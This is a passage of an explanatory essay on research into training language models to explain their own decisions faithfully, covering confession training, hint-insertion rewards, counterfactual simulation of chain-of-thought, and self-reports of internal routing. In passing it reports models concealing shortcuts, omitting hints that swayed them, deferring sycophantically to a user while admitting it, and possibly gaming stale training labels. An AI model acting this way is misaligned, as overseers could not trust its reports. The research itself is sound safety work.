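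A judge can do better by checking the explanation against a record of what the model did. OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, follows this approach. A version of GPT-5 first answers a request and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the account only for honesty, and confessing to a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI found that the model often confessed to faults its answer had concealed, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest. But this reward mainly removes a reason to hide known misconduct. It doesn't give the model access to causes it couldn't already report, and a judge who reads the record can more easily check whether the model broke a rule than why it did.

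Measured behaviour offers a way to check some of the causes. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a suggestion into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. One of their examples says that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and asks whether Jordan wanted to help or to take credit. Adding that Jordan did this "secretly" might change the answer from helping to taking credit. The reward is

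$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions it. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would earn only half the possible reward.

The correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the model and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. If errors were evenly split between false mentions and omissions, these correlations would mean that the explanations were right about the word's influence in about 77% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

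Cheah and colleagues also trained copies of the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became about as good at detecting influence, but their explanations still did not mention it. Teaching a model to detect an influence may therefore not be enough to make it mention that influence unprompted.

The results for suggestions from a user are less certain. The paper gives the same two correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training. An exact match in both models is unlikely, so the figures need checking. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on suggestions after training on inserted words, but training on suggestions didn't help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

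Under this method, a model could also improve its score by changing its decisions instead of its explanations. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered, and they kept using those labels while training changed the models, so a model could learn to make decisions that fit the old labels. The researchers acknowledge that this may account for part of the gain.

Even with fresh labels and a perfect score, the explanations might not be grounded. The bank could rerun each application with a different postcode and reward the model for citing the postcode only when the decision changed. The model might learn that postcodes usually matter for applicants from three districts, and cite the postcode for every applicant from those districts. Its explanations would be accurate, but an outsider could learn the same rule from the same data. If a software update later made a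 fourth district count against applicants, the model would still cite the postcode only for the original three.

### 35 points on hints, 2 on ordinary questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied a reward from measured behaviour to written reasoning. A second model, the simulator, read a question containing a hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicted what that model would answer without the hint. The reasoning counted as good if the prediction was right:

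$$F = \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_h, r, y_h, x) = y\right]$$

Here $g$ is the simulator's prediction, $x_h$ and $y_h$ are the hinted question and its answer, $r$ is the reasoning, and $x$ and $y$ are the question and answer without the hint. If the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it up to ten times, stating plainly that the hint had influenced it, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

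They scored hint detection by combining the share of influenced answers that the simulator caught with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}}$$

A simulator that correctly identifies 40% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer and 90% of the cases where it didn't scores 60%. A simulator that always attributed the answer to the hint would score zero, because it would be wrong in every case where the hint had no influence.

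Training raised this score by about 35 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator did no better after training when it saw only the answers, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Training also worked better than asking for more faithful reasoning. Even with the best prompt, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower than the trained version.

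In one example, training made a model disclose that it was deferring to the user but didn't make it defer less. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" without mentioning this opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, but wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective and answered "no".

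Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary questions. Another model wrote a variant of each question, for example by replacing "most" with "least", and the simulator had to predict the trained model's answer to the variant from its reasoning about the original. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the gain came from answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. On the other two, seeing the reasoning improved accuracy by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points after.

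The figures of 35 and 2 aren't on the same scale, because one is a score for detecting hints and the other is plain accuracy on a task where the simulator already got most answers right. But Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so the difference in scale doesn't fully explain the contrast. Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast as a warning that hint tests may overstate how well a method works in general, so they trained on a wider range of behaviour in CHIVE.

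A model can easily learn to report that a hint affected its answer, because the training always concerns the same kind of influence. The model can detect a suggestion in the prompt and learn when such suggestions usually change its answer. Explanations that help someone predict its answer to a related question are harder to learn, because they have to state the principle the model applied, and no single phrase in the prompt reveals that principle.

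Training can help much more with some hints than with others. After training, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints towards an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an answer as incorrect. If the model had learned to report whatever swayed it, it should have improved substantially on both. Models often handle negation badly, and Hase and Potts suggest this may explain the gap, but it would still limit what anyone can learn from the reasoning.

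Training on written reasoning also carries a risk of teaching models to deceive, and Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe for the most advanced models because of this. Hase and Potts reduce the risk for the influences they test by rewarding models for disclosing them. If a developer also rewarded reasoning for looking harmless, the model would have an incentive to omit other influences.

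### Training a model to read its own gauges

Another approach is to train models to report states that engineers can measure exactly. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) compares this to proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. His main example is the mixture-of-experts network, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts and a router picks a few of them for every token. A model might be asked which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", a question with a definite answer that appears nowhere in the text.

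Training changes the network's routing, so a correct answer recorded earlier may no longer match the network's state. A model trained on such answers could improve only by guessing from context. Geiping therefore read each correct answer from the same run of the network that he used for training, which avoids the problem with Cheah and colleagues' labels.

The table shows the accuracy of LFM2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, after training. The lookup table always gives the most common answer for the same word and layer.

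| Question about a given word | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked first? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the likeliest next token, apart from the one that followed? | Below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did the final prediction settle? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
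| What share of the routing weight went to the leading expert? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned to answer the first three questions far better than the lookup table did, but barely learned to answer the last two. The model correctly answered 45% of the routing questions that the table got wrong.

This doesn't yet show privileged access. The lookup table is a weak comparison because it ignores the surrounding text, which also affects routing. Another model trained on the same answers might have learned to predict the routing from the whole passage, and LFM2.5 might have learned to do the same.

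Geiping found cases where the model's state changed naturally while the text stayed the same. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process several texts together, and this can change the routing by swapping the order of two nearly tied experts. In these cases, the model usually named one of the two experts but did no better than chance at saying which had come first. By Geiping's own definition, a natural change in the state should change the report even when the text is identical, but it didn't in these cases.

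That is a very demanding test, since the two states barely differ. When Geiping forced larger changes in the routing, models that had practised in conversation usually named the new expert more often than chance would predict. They failed when he replaced the leading expert with a random one, though that change may also disrupt the processing that produces the report. The results with larger changes are some evidence that the reports are grounded in the routing, but the near-ties show that they don't track it exactly.

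Training the model to report these states left its results on tests of honesty, truthfulness and faithful reasoning broadly the same. After training on questions about its next-token predictions, it reported detecting an injected thought in 20.6% of trials with an injection, up from none, but also in 34.9% of trials without one. It had become more likely to answer "yes" but no better at distinguishing trials with an injection from those without.

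### Changing the preference and asking again

Researchers could test whether training can produce faithful reports by giving three copies of one model the same random preferences. They would leave the first copy's reports untrained. They would reward the second according to ratings from judges who see only its explanations, and the third according to how closely the weights it states match the weights measured from its choices. They would train the second and third copies' reports on half of the characters and test all three copies on the other half.

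Researchers would then change the preferences directly. For each test character, they could train two small adapters that differ only in one preference, such as whether Macbeth likes or dislikes high ceilings. They would use only the model's choices to find the parts of the adapters responsible for that preference, then swap those parts between the two adapters until the choices reversed. If the weight the model says it gives to high ceilings also reversed, its report would be grounded in the preference behind the choices. If the stated weight stayed the same, the report would depend on something else, even if it had been accurate before the swap.

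The judges' copy would probably state sensible preferences both before and after the exchange. The important comparison is between the untrained copy and the copy rewarded when its reports match its behaviour. If that reward made reports more accurate but no more likely to reflect the exchange, it would have taught the model facts about itself that could go out of date.

The same copies should also explain decisions of a kind their training didn't cover. They could compare two job applicants in both orders, answer questions with a hint against one option, or describe code with misleading parameter names. The researchers would check whether the explanations mentioned each influence only when it affected the decision. A different model trained on the same reports would try to explain the same decisions. If the trained copy was more accurate than both the untrained copy and the other model,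 it would have learned a general way of reporting what influences it. If its advantage disappeared outside the planted preferences, developers would have to train and test each kind of report separately.
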